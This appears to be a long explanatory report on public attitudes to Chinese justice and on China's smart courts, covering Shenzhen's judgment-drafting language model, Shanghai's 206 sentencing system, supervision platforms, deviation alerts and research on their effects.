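Michelson and Read (2011), in *Public Attitudes toward Official Justice in Beijing and Rural China*, used the same kind of evidence to argue that two opposing accounts of Chinese justice are both correct. Journalists and scholars had described pervasive abuses, while surveys found a contented public. In a passage Whiting quotes, Michelson and Read attribute the favorable opinions largely to how few people had any experience of the system.

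*Mobilizing the Law in China* (2006), by the political scientist Mary Gallagher, examines what happens to people as they gain that experience. She spent 16 months at a legal aid center in Shanghai and interviewed 50 people it had helped with labor disputes. They had arrived with high hopes and only a vague idea of their rights. By the end they felt more capable of using the law but thought the legal system less fair and less effective, a change Gallagher calls "informed disenchantment." Many still planned further lawsuits or helped friends and relatives with theirs.

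In *Users and Non-Users*, Gallagher and Wang (2011) looked for the same pattern in a 2005 survey of four cities. They asked people to imagine that a company had dismissed them 18 months before their contract ended and refused to pay compensation. Among those who said they would act, 78% of people who had never had a labor dispute would go to court, compared with 63% of people who had. When asked which remedy worked best, 49% of the first group and 29% of the second chose court. Another 16% of the second group said that nothing worked, compared with 3% of the first.

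These gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, although only 82 people in the survey had been in a dispute. Very few of them had gone to court. Most had tried mediation, arbitration or a government office, so judges can't be responsible for all of their disappointment.

One disappointed interviewee, the head of a trade union at a state-owned company in Shenyang, gave up after going to court more than twenty times without getting a response. Another, a textile worker in Wuxi, discovered too late that the city had an arbitration committee that might have recovered her wages. She now sends friends there, and one of them has gone to court on her advice.

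Her behavior suggests that using the courts is not a reliable sign of trusting them. Someone can think the system is unfair and still sue, because suing is the best chance of getting paid. A ruler may be fairly content with that, since a worker preparing a lawsuit may be less likely to organize a strike.

Contact with the law doesn't disappoint everyone. Gallagher and Wang found that older city workers from state companies tended to be the most disillusioned, while younger rural migrants at private companies were more positive. The older workers had lost privileges from the socialist system, whereas the migrants were gaining new rights. In a later book, Gallagher finds that highly educated workers are more likely to use the law and to be satisfied with the results. Gallagher and Wang also cite a Wisconsin study in which people who had recently been to court thought better of the courts than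 people who hadn't. This suggests that the decline in China has something to do with how its legal system treated people, rather than with litigation as such.

### How a disappointing court can stay popular

In Michelson's surveys, only 3% of people in Beijing and 5% in the countryside had ever had any experience of the courts. With so few users, their opinions hardly affect the average. Suppose 70% of people without experience approve of the courts, but only 30% of people with experience do. If 3% of the population has experience, overall approval is

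0.97 × 70% + 0.03 × 30% = 68.8%

In this illustration, most people who have used the courts no longer approve of them, but this lowers overall approval by just over one percentage point. If 40% of the population had used the courts, approval would fall to 54%. These figures assume that users don't share their opinions with others. Gallagher's plaintiffs did share theirs, though much of what they passed on was advice about how to sue.

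Some of the gap between users and non-users may have existed before anyone went to court. A worker whose employer has withheld months of wages may already think badly of the authorities, and the hardest disputes are the most likely to reach a judge. Michelson found that people rated the legal system below informal sources of help even when he compared similar problems, but he surveyed each person only once, so he couldn't see whether anyone's opinion changed. The experiments and the campaign Whiting studied are better evidence of cause and effect, but they show how people react to law they have mostly read or heard about.

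People who are disappointed with a court also don't necessarily blame the ruler. Whiting reviews research finding that Chinese villagers trust the central government more than the local authorities, and often believe that it means well even when it can't make local officials obey. Someone who believes this can lose a case and blame the local judge without thinking less of the leadership.

### What AI could add

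None of these studies involved AI, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. The findings apply most obviously to the two steps that raised perceived legitimacy in Country W, enforcement by trained staff and explanation on request, because AI could make both much cheaper.

A government could advertise software that applies the same standard to every case, much as Country W's regulator trained and examined its reviewers. If people respond as they did in the experiment, the government might not have to publish the standard. But respondents gave credit to trained people and may not give it to software. The government would also have to convince people that the software was consistent, whereas the story about Country W established consistency in one sentence.

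Explanation looks more promising for a ruler, because its effect was about twice as large and didn't depend on a formal rule. Many offices ignore people like Mr Zhang because answering each one takes an employee's time, which an LLM would save. The benefit would probably be smaller where officials already reply, and it might fade once people came to expect one.

Explanations also go to the people affected by the decisions, who are best placed to discover how a procedure works. A system that answered every complaint would give far more people direct experience of the procedure. Any answer might have been an improvement for the union leader in Shenyang. But if thousands of people received courteous replies and none of them got a decision changed, some would compare notes, and informed disenchantment could spread well beyond the few who now go to court. People might also find it harder to blame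 a local judge if a single national system wrote the replies.

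## What do China's smart courts actually do?

Human judges still decide the cases in China's smart courts, but software does much of the supporting work. It sorts new cases, summarises files, finds earlier judgments and, in a small but growing number of courts, drafts the reasons that the losing side will read.

The programme grew out of a long effort to computerise the courts. The president of the SPC told the national legislature about plans to do this in 1986, and a court in Nanjing tested an internal network in 1995. The SPC adopted the name "smart court" in 2016. In April 2017 it issued an opinion (here a policy document for lower courts, not a judgment) calling for all court business to go online. In another opinion that August, it told judges to search for similar cases before deciding and to write a report on what they found. Judges had good reason to want help, because a recent reform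 had cut their number by 43%, to about 120,000, and they were hearing more than 20 million cases a year.

By 2022, according to Chen's *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, the head of the SPC's information centre had written that the system reached the desk of every working judge. The centre also claimed that AI had cut judges' average workload by more than a third and saved Chinese citizens 1.7 billion working hours in three years. These estimates depend heavily on how long officials assume the work would have taken without the software.

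### A civil case from filing to publication

Suppose a furniture maker delivers 200 chairs to a hotel, and the hotel refuses to pay the 400,000 yuan bill. The furniture maker files a claim online and uploads the contract, the delivery notes and the messages between the two companies.

Software then scores the case for complexity and expected time, compares the score with each judge's current workload, experience and past performance, and suggests a judge. A court can also set the software to assign cases without anyone's approval. Either way, the people who set the scores have some influence over which judge hears a case.

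Courts also separate simple cases from complicated ones. The SPC has encouraged this since 2016, on the grounds that more than 70% of cases involve clear rules and no real dispute about the facts. If the hotel admits that it received the chairs but can't pay for them, the case can go through a quick procedure with a largely standard judgment.

Before any hearing, the court may encourage the two companies to settle. To help parties reach a settlement, some courts and mediation platforms estimate what a judge would probably decide. In 2017, judges, law professors and programmers built such a system for road accidents in Sichuan province. The software extracts facts such as the weather, the traffic signs and the driver's details from police records, and matches each fact to a legal rule. It then suggests an outcome based on patterns in tens of thousands of earlier decisions by police and judges.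 Officials and users of the online mediation platform can see the suggestion.

A driver who learns that courts usually award about 60% of a claim like hers may well accept 55% and avoid months of waiting. She also gives up her chance to tell a judge what happened, a chance many of the New Jersey litigants wanted badly enough to turn down private settlements. If the earlier decisions were biased, the estimate will probably be biased too, and she has no easy way to find out.

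Courts in Suzhou give judges a "judicial assistant" that reviews case files, answers questions about them and drafts documents. According to China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts* (2025), about 655 judges there have used it in 132,000 cases since the start of 2024, and it roughly halved the time spent on reading and drafting in most of those cases.

Some courts have built more specialised tools for evidence. Keqiao, a district of Shaoxing with a large textile industry, has many copyright disputes over fabric patterns. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* reports that judges there can compare a disputed pattern with more than 103,000 registered artworks. Previously they had to rely on whatever the two sides submitted. This sort of tool probably makes judgments more accurate, although it can't show whether someone is lying.

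The next step is similar-case recommendation, in which the software shows the judge earlier judgments about unpaid deliveries, with facts and legal issues like those in the chair case. Chinese judges don't have to follow precedent as English or American judges do, but a judge can more easily defend a decision that is consistent with earlier ones if someone questions it later. That could make judges more consistent, more cautious or both.

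Once the judge has decided, software fills in a standard document with the parties' names, the claims and the procedural history, and checks it for mistakes. In most courts the judge still has to write the reasons.

The court may then publish the judgment on a national website, China Judgments Online. Courts publish much less there than they used to, according to figures in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

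| Year | Judgments published online (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 |
| 2021 | 14.9 |
| 2022 | 10.4 |
| 2023 | 5.0 |
| 2024 | 9.7 |
| 2025 | 11.0 |

The SPC has presented the recovery as progress on transparency. Global Times' *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024* (2024) reported the court's announcement that publication had risen 67.3% over the previous year. But the increase was so large partly because courts published so few judgments in 2023, and they still published 43% fewer in 2025 than in 2020. In January 2024 the SPC also opened a second database of judgments that only court staff can search. The judge in the chair case can therefore probably see similar cases that the furniture maker's lawyer can't.

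### Internet courts

China has three Internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, which hold most of their hearings online. They hear disputes about online shopping, small online loans, copyright, domain names and damage to reputations online, as well as some lawsuits against officials who regulate the internet.

Human judges decide the cases in China's smart courts, though people outside China sometimes imagine robot judges. Most of the changes are in where hearings take place and how parties submit evidence. Beijing's Internet court, for example, worked with the technology company Baidu on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter afterwards. The blockchain helps a judge check that nobody has changed a screenshot since a party recorded it, but not whether the screenshot was genuine when it was recorded.

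### Criminal cases in Shanghai

China's best-known system for criminal cases is Shanghai's 206 system. The city's High Court built it with about 300 technicians from iFlytek, a company known for speech and language software.

The developers originally wanted to catch weak evidence before it reached a courtroom. Police officers get a checklist of the evidence they need for each type of offence, and the software points out gaps and contradictions, for example when a suspect's two confessions put a theft on different days. In court, the software recognises speech, displays documents as people mention them, and assesses whether the evidence as a whole meets the legal standard of proof. Since December 2018 the system has connected the police, prosecutors and courts, so officials can handle a case from investigation to parole on one platform.

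Some of this could protect suspects. The prosecutors' version contains thresholds for arresting and prosecuting people for 71 types of offence. Prosecutors who order an arrest against the software's recommendation may have to justify the decision.

The system also suggests sentences. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) explains that it compares each case with past verdicts on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. Prosecutors may show the prediction to defendants when they negotiate a guilty plea. A prosecutor might say that the software predicts three to five years, and offer to recommend three in return for a plea. Defendants now plead guilty in the hope of a lighter sentence in 87% of criminal cases in China, so the prediction can influence a case long before a judge sees the file.

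Wu and Lin had access to data from Shanghai's prosecutors. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time than cases without it. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI support and 65.6% of those they recommended without it.

These differences may be partly because prosecutors used the software more often in simple cases, which are quicker anyway and leave less to disagree about. Judges in Shanghai also work with the 206 system. If it shows judges much the same sentence as it shows prosecutors, a judge's agreement is not an independent check on the recommendation. Higher acceptance could then reflect the shared software rather than better recommendations.

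Defence lawyers have no access to the system and can't challenge its calculations. Wu and Lin report that these lawyers often don't know prosecutors are using it. A defendant may have a hearing and a lawyer and still never get to dispute the number that most influenced the sentence.

### How widely courts use these tools

Official statistics suggest that nearly every Chinese court is a smart court. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) cites a 2023 report on court technology in which 97% of courts used automatic similar-case recommendation, 91% used sentencing tools and 98% used generative AI.

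The 98% figure is hard to take literally. The SPC launched its own LLM only in November 2024, and two years later it was still describing AI-assisted adjudication as a pilot in some courts. The figure may include courts whose software only fills in templates. All three figures count courts rather than cases, so a court where one judge has tried a tool could count as much as a court where everyone relies on it.

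| Function | How far courts use it |
|---|---|
| Online filing, electronic files and case allocation | Widely used, though some courts in central and western China still lack fully electronic files |
| Similar-case recommendation | Widely used |
| Transcripts and template documents | Widely used |
| Sentencing suggestions | Widely available, but it is unclear how often judges rely on them |
| Estimates of the outcome for litigants | Used in some places for some kinds of case, such as road accidents in Sichuan |
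| Evidence checks that connect police, prosecutors and courts | Used in Shanghai |
| Drafting of reasons by an LLM | Routine in Shenzhen and on trial in 23 courts |
| AI involvement in every verdict in the country | Advertised by the SPC's information centre in 2022 |

According to Yicai, Shanghai has concentrated on software that finds errors and Suzhou on software that breaks each case into standard elements. Shenzhen has gone furthest in using an LLM to help judges throughout a case.

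### Shenzhen's language model

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe Shenzhen's courts as arguably the first in the world to use an LLM systematically to write judicial opinions. The city's Intermediate People's Court started the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. It assigned 11 judges to the project full-time to test the software and tell the engineers what judges needed. The system went live on 28 June 2024. Over the next five months Liu, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, visited about 20 of the city's judges and developers.

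Liu told Yicai that the developers started with a leading Chinese LLM of the time and trained it further on all of China's current laws, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations. They also used published judgments, legal scholarship and answers from an internal service where judges can ask legal questions. The training data came to about two trillion Chinese characters, and the first version was about as large as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The developers have updated it several times since.

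The system mainly helps judges by summarising the facts and the points in dispute, suggesting questions for the hearing, and drafting the reasons for the judgment. Fu Luqi, a senior judge in the city, told reporters that the system had detected inconsistencies between loan agreements and interest rates in a complicated case. She asked the parties about them and resolved a long dispute in a single hearing.

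Liu and Li found that judges and the model produce a judgment in three steps, which in the chair case might look like this:

1. The judge reaches a first decision. After the hearing, the judge concludes that 20 of the 200 chairs arrived broken and that the hotel owes 360,000 yuan.
2. The model writes reasons for that decision. It describes the evidence about the broken chairs, cites the relevant articles of the Civil Code and explains why the hotel must pay for the other 180.
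3. The judge revises the reasons, perhaps correcting a date and adding a sentence about the hotel's strongest argument, and issues the judgment.

In this order, the judge chooses the winner. But the model has often influenced the case before the first step, because the judge may have already read its summary and used its questions. If the summary leaves out a message in which the hotel complained about the chairs, the judge might never ask about it.

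When a model writes the reasons after the judge has decided, they are also much weaker evidence that the judge thought carefully. Two pages of careful reasons used to be hard to write without careful thought, but a model can write two good pages for either side. Judges have always been able to decide first and find reasons later, but they had to find the reasons themselves, and sometimes discovered that they couldn't. Liu and Li suggest that generated reasons could also reinforce a judge's mistakes, although their experiment with real judges gave mixed results.

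Liu and Li expect the three steps to last however good AI becomes, because judges remain responsible for the judgment. They are probably right about the official procedure, but judges could drift away from it in practice. A busy judge could ask the AI for reasons supporting each outcome and choose the more convincing draft, and the published judgment would look the same as one that followed the procedure.

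One worry about any LLM is that it will invent laws. Sprick describes tests on LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks, in which models predicted criminal sentences well but were much worse at citing and applying the right article of a law. Shenzhen's system reduces this risk by looking up legal texts in a database while it writes. Liu considers the remaining risk of factual errors very low, and says that many judges who use the system agree. Results from a public test of the system would be better evidence than these opinions.

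Many judges resisted the system at first because they had to learn a new way of working, but most changed their minds after trying it. One experienced judge of company disputes told Liu that a judge could miss a detail even with careful notes, whereas the AI didn't omit any. Judges who handle small loans have been less interested, because their cases rarely need complicated reasons. Some other judges find the system of little use in the hardest cases.

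The system at first covered only civil and commercial cases, but it now also covers criminal and administrative ones. It can therefore help write the reasons for a ruling when a citizen sues an official. In 2026 the court added an agent that can plan and carry out several steps by itself to answer a judge's question about the case file.

### What the efficiency figures can show

By mid-2026 Shenzhen's courts had used the system in more than 600,000 cases. That number is plausible. The courts concluded 87,000 civil and commercial cases between July and September 2024, a rate of nearly 700,000 over two years, and officials said early on that judges were using the system in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. But a case counts as assisted whether the model drafted the whole judgment or only proofread a notice, so the total doesn't measure how much the model contributed.

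The best-known claim about China's smart courts concerns their speed. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports the court's announcement that its judges averaged 744 cases each in 2025. That was 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average in Guangdong, the surrounding province.

The 50% increase is hard to interpret because its baseline year, 2024, already included half a year with the system. The baseline figure is also uncertain. Zheng's figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024, but Newsgd reported that year that 1,173 judges were handling over 700,000 cases annually, or about 600 each. From a baseline of 600, the increase would be about 25%. The two caseload figures may count different things, such as cases received and cases finished.

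From July to September 2024, the courts concluded 31% more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the monthly number per judge rose by 48.5%. If both figures cover the same judges and months, about 12% fewer judges were sharing the work, which would raise the average per judge even if nobody used AI. A 31% increase also seems very large for the first three months of a system that many judges were reluctant to use. The courts may have changed other things at the same time.

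A court can also greatly increase its cases per judge by processing large batches of similar loan claims, which are the cases where judges found the system least useful. Officials say that preparing a document now takes less than five minutes instead of an hour, but that figure doesn't measure how long a judge then spends checking it.

The savings may still be real. Most of the judges who tried the system kept using it, and a furniture maker who gets paid in two months instead of six is better off. The court could measure the effect properly by giving a new version to randomly chosen judges first, then comparing their speed, errors and the number of successful appeals against their rulings with those of colleagues who don't have it yet.

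Even reliable figures on speed would be little evidence of fairness. A judge who averages 744 cases a year handles about three every working day, which leaves less than three hours for each case, including the hearing, the first decision and the revision of the reasons. Whether the judge decides and the model only assists, as the rule requires, depends on what the judge can do in that time.

### The rules, and the move to other courts

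The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion on judicial AI says that AI may not replace a judge in making a decision, however advanced the technology becomes, and that the judge remains responsible. Courts may use AI's output only as a reference, either for deciding cases or for supervising how judges decide them. The same opinion called for a working system of judicial AI by 2025 and full use across the courts by 2030.

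In November 2024 the SPC's publishing house launched the Faxin LLM, a national model built by a university laboratory and a private company. China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024) reported that the platform had gathered 320 million pieces of legal data. Its sources include China Judgments Online, a smaller collection of selected cases, a legal library and the internal service where judges ask questions. The SPC intends the platform for both judges and the public.

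Since then senior judges have mostly talked about caution. In September 2025 the SPC judge Liu Guixiang warned of bias, opacity and leaks of private information (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). In March 2026 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must only assist and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, which Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) described as a red line.

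The SPC has built the functions of Shenzhen's system into the national platform on which courts handle their cases. By September 2026, 23 lower and intermediate courts in 11 provinces were testing them, according to Sina's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), and the SPC planned to widen the pilot and then extend it nationwide. Liu thinks this is safer than leaving judges to use commercial chatbots privately, as many already do, because the chatbots can leak confidential files. But the expansion will be expensive, and courts with few cases and incomplete electronic files may not gain much from it.

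The Supreme People's Court (SPC) is drafting more detailed rules for this kind of AI. Its *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), published on 20 November, describes two meetings at which legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials discussed a draft opinion on AI-assisted adjudication. Some wanted a separate chapter on what courts may never use AI for. Others asked for ethical tests before a system goes into use and monitoring afterwards, or for the SPC to consult more of the judges who hear ordinary cases. The participants agreed that courts must put quality before speed and should not rush ahead to attract attention.

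The Supreme People's Court was still collecting comments when Legal Daily's *听取各方面意见 规范人工智能辅助审判工作* (2026) covered the meetings on 23 November, and the court does not appear to have issued the opinion by early December. A different opinion, which it issued on 7 September, is about lawsuits over AI, such as those involving faked voices or self-driving cars, according to the court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026).

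The participants in the November meetings also agreed that court presidents and division heads must carry out their duty to supervise trials. So although the judge has the final say over the software, superiors will still oversee the judge.

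## Do smart courts make Chinese judges more impartial or more obedient?

Smart courts could make judges both more impartial and more obedient, because software that protects a judge from a county official can also let the judge's superiors watch more closely. Suppose a cement company owned by a county government owes 2 million yuan to a supplier from another province. The supplier sues in the county's court, and the county chief phones the judge to point out how many jobs the company provides. Such local interference, which also includes bribes and favors for old classmates, serves people near the court, often against Beijing's wishes.

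Now suppose 60 villagers sue the same county for taking their land for a railway that is part of a national plan. The party's leaders may want the railway built on time and without protests, whatever the law says about the land. Central interference happens when officials steer a case to serve national policy or prevent unrest.

One court platform can handle both lawsuits. It can record everyone who accesses the supplier's file and warn the court's leaders if the judge sides with the cement company when most judges would not, which probably improves the supplier's chances. It can also tell those leaders that 60 villagers are suing a government before the judge has opened the file. The villagers' chances then depend on what the leaders do with that warning.

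### Why court leaders wanted a new way to supervise

Chinese judges used to need a superior's signature before many of their judgments took effect. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) explains that this approval system gave court presidents and division heads wide discretion over outcomes, left little trace and led to widespread corruption.

In 2015 the Supreme People's Court (SPC) stopped leaders from approving judgments in cases they had not heard themselves. It also made judges responsible for their decisions for life and required courts to record interventions in cases. According to research that Papagianneas reviews, judges gained real autonomy and had far fewer opportunities for corruption. Judges had a strong reason to resist pressure, and leaders feared that a recorded intervention could ruin their careers. The research attributes these gains to the new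 rules and to Xi Jinping's tighter control of local institutions, so the gains are weak evidence that software reduces corruption.

The reform also made court leaders nervous. They still had to ensure that judgments were politically acceptable, but many stopped supervising because they couldn't tell lawful supervision from illegal interference. They worried that judges were deciding similar cases differently and that leaders were losing control of sensitive cases.

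The SPC had left them one way in, through "trial supervision and management", the power of court presidents and division heads to oversee cases that other judges hear. They could ask a judge to report on four types of case:

- group disputes that might threaten social stability
- difficult cases with a large effect on society
- cases that might conflict with a decision of the same court or a higher one
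- cases in which someone has accused the judge of breaking the rules

Supervising the cases on the list can protect litigants from local interference, as when a judge is accused of taking bribes, but it can also expose them to central interference, as in group disputes. In 2021 the SPC set out what leaders may do in these cases and declared that doing so within their authority is not interference. It also let them supervise other cases when they consider it necessary, so the list does little to limit them.

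### How automated supervision works

The intermediate court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, built a supervision platform that an official report presented as a model in 2020. The villagers' lawsuit would go through it roughly like this:

1. The software flags the case. It extracts data from the new file and runs them through a decision tree, using lists that the court has drawn up for criminal, civil and administrative cases. The court's rules cover disputes with many litigants and cases against a government department of the same rank as the court, so the villagers might qualify on both grounds. The judge and the filing department can also flag a case.
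2. The platform alerts a court leader and color-codes the progress of the supervision. Each court decides in advance how sensitive different cases are. The platform also reports the more serious ones to the court above, which can take over the supervision.
3. The leader responds by choosing from a list. The options under the court's rules include reading the file, attending the hearing, asking the judge for a report, sending the judge similar cases and, when necessary, replacing the judge. The leader may not rewrite the judgment or give oral instructions. A leader who disagrees with the judge has to refer the case to a meeting of professional judges, whose advice is not binding, or to the adjudication committee, a group of court leaders who review the case materials.
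4. The platform permanently records why it flagged the case, what the leader did and why, and how the supervision ended. It also records a leader's failure to respond.

These limits benefit the supplier. The system gives a court president no function for helping the cement company, and an unusual intervention leaves a record that a higher court can find.

They do less for the villagers. The court president can't change the judgment but can replace the judge, and the new judge will probably guess why. The alerts go to court leaders and higher courts, so the villagers may see only an ordinary hearing and judgment. Mubarak sent sensitive cases to military courts, but a government with a flagging system can leave them in the ordinary courts and still treat them differently. Papagianneas, using Fraenkel's terms, describes supervision as a channel through which the prerogative state enters the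 normative state without upsetting it.

Jiangxi province's high court built a platform for every court in the province, partly because staff had been spotting sensitive cases haphazardly and some reached the leadership too late. The platform also searches for cases that have dragged on too long and sends warnings about procedural errors at 41 points where judges' integrity may be at risk.

When a higher court overturns a judgment or sends it back, Jiangxi's platform invites the original judge to object, and the higher court's judge can then defend the decision. If they still disagree, a committee at the provincial high court reviews the case. This could improve decisions at both levels. But the court admitted in its own report that lower-court judges were reluctant to object, that higher-court judges disliked it when they did, and that some local courts hardly used the platform.

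Papagianneas relies mainly on reports that courts wrote about their own systems. The reports show convincingly what court leaders wanted, and courts in Hebei, Zhejiang, Beijing and Xiamen have built similar platforms. But the reports can't show how judges and court leaders behave when they use these systems.

The most obvious way for court leaders to bypass the platform is to phone the judge. Researchers had already found that court leaders avoided recording their interventions, whether lawful or not. Judges went along because these leaders influenced their careers and because a record could trigger an investigation that hurt everyone involved. Yibin's rules prohibit oral instructions, but the SPC's 2021 national rules do not explicitly prohibit them.

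A court president could also misuse the official channel. Suppose the county chief asks the president to stop the villagers from winning, purely to protect the county's budget. The platform has already flagged the case, so the president can replace the judge and give social stability as the reason. Local interference then looks like authorised supervision in the record. The higher court might notice, but the local court helps decide which cases are sensitive enough to report to it.

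### Alerts about unusual judgments

Deviation alerts warn a judge or a superior that a draft decision departs from the pattern of similar cases. They can affect any judgment, whereas flagging concerns a small number of cases. The SPC's Faxin platform had a version of these alerts before it had an LLM. *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023) reports that the platform warned judges who strayed too far from the average judgment in similar cases, and that straying could seriously affect a judge's career.

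Legal scholar Jiajun Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) uses fieldwork and court documents to describe how such alerts work now. Judges must justify a deviation to the court's leaders before proceeding, and some platforms automatically suggest a "correction." One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person."

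Judges in one Jiangsu court told Luo that software which drafts whole judgments offered "multiple-choice justice," with little room to add their own views. In Shenzhen, by contrast, the judge decides first and the model then writes the reasons. The Jiangsu software seems hard to reconcile with the Supreme People's Court's rule that AI must not replace the judge's decision, even if a judge gives final approval. Luo does not report the number of interviews, so it is unclear how common this experience is.

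If nobody checks judges' justifications carefully, the alerts may discourage more honest exceptions than corrupt ones. Suppose that justifying an unusual judgment takes a day's work and loses the judge some goodwill. An honest judge who thinks a case is exceptional gains nothing personally by doing this, but a judge with a 50,000-yuan bribe may do it gladly. If someone does check, the corrupt judge has much more to lose, and the alert becomes a useful tool against bribery. A clever judge could still avoid setting it off by finding facts that make the case resemble a different group of cases.

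The software's effect also depends on which cases it uses for comparison. Suppose suppliers like the cement company's creditor win 90% of such claims nationally but only 40% in this county, because its judges protect local companies. A judgment for the cement company looks suspicious if the software uses national cases, but if it uses only the county's cases, a judgment for the supplier might look suspicious instead.

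The SPC's 2017 instructions told judges to look for similar cases from their own court, which helps that court stay consistent but could also preserve its biases. Luo reports that court authorities, rather than the law, often decide what counts as a similar case. Comparing cases nationally would do more to expose local favoritism, but it would also let whoever chooses the reference cases influence judgments across the country.

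Smart courts can give judges some protection. Zheng, in *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts* (2020), points out that judges can defend a decision by showing that it fits a pattern. If a county chief phones to ask for a ruling in favor of a cement company, the judge can reply that the system would flag it. This excuse works well against a county official but less well against a superior who can override the alert.

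Zheng, a law professor in Shanghai, concludes that technology has strengthened hierarchical control over judges. Besides the alerts, courts give each judge an annual performance score based on the number and difficulty of their cases, their background, and the share of their time spent judging. The score affects the judge's career, so judges have reason to please their superiors even in cases those superiors never supervise.

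He also worries that judges may be biased towards the companies that build their software. iFlytek, which helped build Shanghai's criminal case system, reported 459 million yuan in revenue from court services over six months in 2019. A platform designed to detect bribes might not detect a court's reluctance to rule against its supplier.

### What officials mean by fairness

The SPC says that smart courts should make people feel fairness and justice in every case. To find out what it means by this, Papagianneas and Junius analysed its policy documents, rules and development plans, along with reports by local courts. They found a strong emphasis on procedure, meaning that judges should answer to their superiors, follow the same steps for everyone, and let the public see more of their work.

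A defender of the rule of law could agree with much of that but might disagree about its purpose. Papagianneas and Junius argue that, in these documents, procedure serves the party's legitimacy, social stability and the convenience of court users. If the party ultimately decides what is fair, a court leader can make a case fairer by intervening through the correct procedure. By this standard, the court treats the villagers fairly if it supervises all similar land disputes the same way, even if every group like theirs loses.

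Tyler found that people want more than consistency from an authority, but several of the documents treat human judgment mainly as a source of error. One court report praised the court's software because it "effectively eliminates the human factor."

Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that courts in China, the United States, Britain and Australia all endorse "fairness" and "transparency" as principles for AI in courts, but interpret and apply these words very differently. A shared list of principles could therefore hide a disagreement about whether judges should be able to defy the government.

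Papagianneas and Junius may read too much ideology into bureaucratic documents, which can't show what individual judges believe. Some of the rules also give litigants useful rights. For example, courts need litigants' informed consent to hear their cases online, and litigants can withdraw it at any time. Papagianneas and Junius think these rights exist mainly to keep litigants content and that the state could suspend the rights whenever it wants. That may be true, but a litigant who can insist on an ordinary hearing still benefits.

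Scholars also disagree about whether weaker judges are a side effect of smart courts or one of their aims. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes China's courts as world leaders in using automated pattern analysis to monitor judges. It presents diminished judicial authority as a risk, along with new blind spots in the state's view of its own officials. If judges copied the recommended outcome to avoid alerts, for example, Beijing would learn less from their judgments about what was happening in the counties.

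Papagianneas and Junius reply that closer control may be what the reformers intended. This seems right for the supervision platforms, since the courts that built them named better supervision as a goal. Saving time is at least as plausible a motive for tools that find similar cases or draft documents.

Consistency can even interfere with political control. Chinese judges are supposed to consider the risk of unrest and the needs of weaker parties, and in Wang's *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts*, an interview about the research, Liebman found it hard to see how an algorithm could do so. Automated deviation alerts can partly address this problem by keeping judges' rulings consistent in routine cases, while court leaders decide when a sensitive case calls for an exception.

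Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, Caixin reported. According to Yicai, some people inside the courts also worry that software that drafts judgments could influence decisions judges are supposed to make independently.

### What researchers have measured

There is much less evidence about how smart courts affect judgments than about how they are meant to work. In *Towards smarter and fairer justice?* (2021), Papagianneas reviewed 55 Chinese articles on smart courts published by November 2019. Only six of them included a case study, a survey or visits to courts. Two years later, Papagianneas and Junius wrote that there was still no empirical proof that Faxin's recommendations made judgments more consistent.

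The most relevant figures come from *Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo, 2025), a preliminary draft about how courts assign cases to judges. A senior judge or another staff member used to choose the judge, which allowed people with connections to get a friendly one. Between 2014 and 2020, eight provinces switched to random assignment and 18 to machine learning, in which software learns from past cases which judge to suggest. Zuo used 66 million published case documents to compare courts before and after the switch, and against courts in provinces that had not yet switched to the same system.

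| Measure | After random assignment | After machine-learning assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (cases handled, appeals and reversals) | Down 0.054 standard deviations | No significant change |
| Effort (length of judgments, laws cited and depth of reasoning) | Down 0.114 standard deviations | No significant change |

These effects are small. If courts' scores followed a bell curve, random assignment would move a court from the middle to about the 48th percentile for performance and the 45th for effort. Performance fell mainly because more people appealed. Zuo suggests that random assignment gave some complex cases to inexperienced judges, whereas machine learning largely reproduced the choices people used to make.

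That may both help and harm impartiality. If a court president used to give the cement company's cases to a friendly judge, software trained on those choices might continue to do so. Random assignment would break the link between the company and the judge, but might lead to a few more appeals. Zuo measured performance and effort rather than favoritism, so we can't tell from the study whether either system made judges more impartial. The study also didn't cover deviation alerts or supervision.

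Researchers will need new measures of effort for courts where an LLM drafts the reasons.

No comparable before-and-after study of sentencing, local favoritism or lawsuits against the government has come to light, although the Chinese-language literature may contain some.

| Outcome | Before-and-after evidence | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals and reversals | Zuo's study of case assignment | Courts may agree because they use the same software |
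| Spread of sentences for similar crimes | None found | Sentences can be consistent and still too harsh |
| Success of outside companies against local ones | None found for smart courts | Companies may avoid courts they expect to be unfair |
| Success of citizens who sue the government | None found | Courts may refuse or settle the strongest cases |

Reversal rates are particularly easy to misread. *AppellateGen* (2026), which introduces a test for AI systems that write appeal judgments, cites Supreme People's Court statistics in which higher courts consistently reversed about 10% to 11% of the cases they heard on appeal. A lower rate could mean that judges were making fewer mistakes, or that they were asking the higher court how to rule before they decided. Reversals count against a court in its performance evaluation, which gives judges a reason to ask. An appeal in such a case goes to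 the same court that gave the advice.

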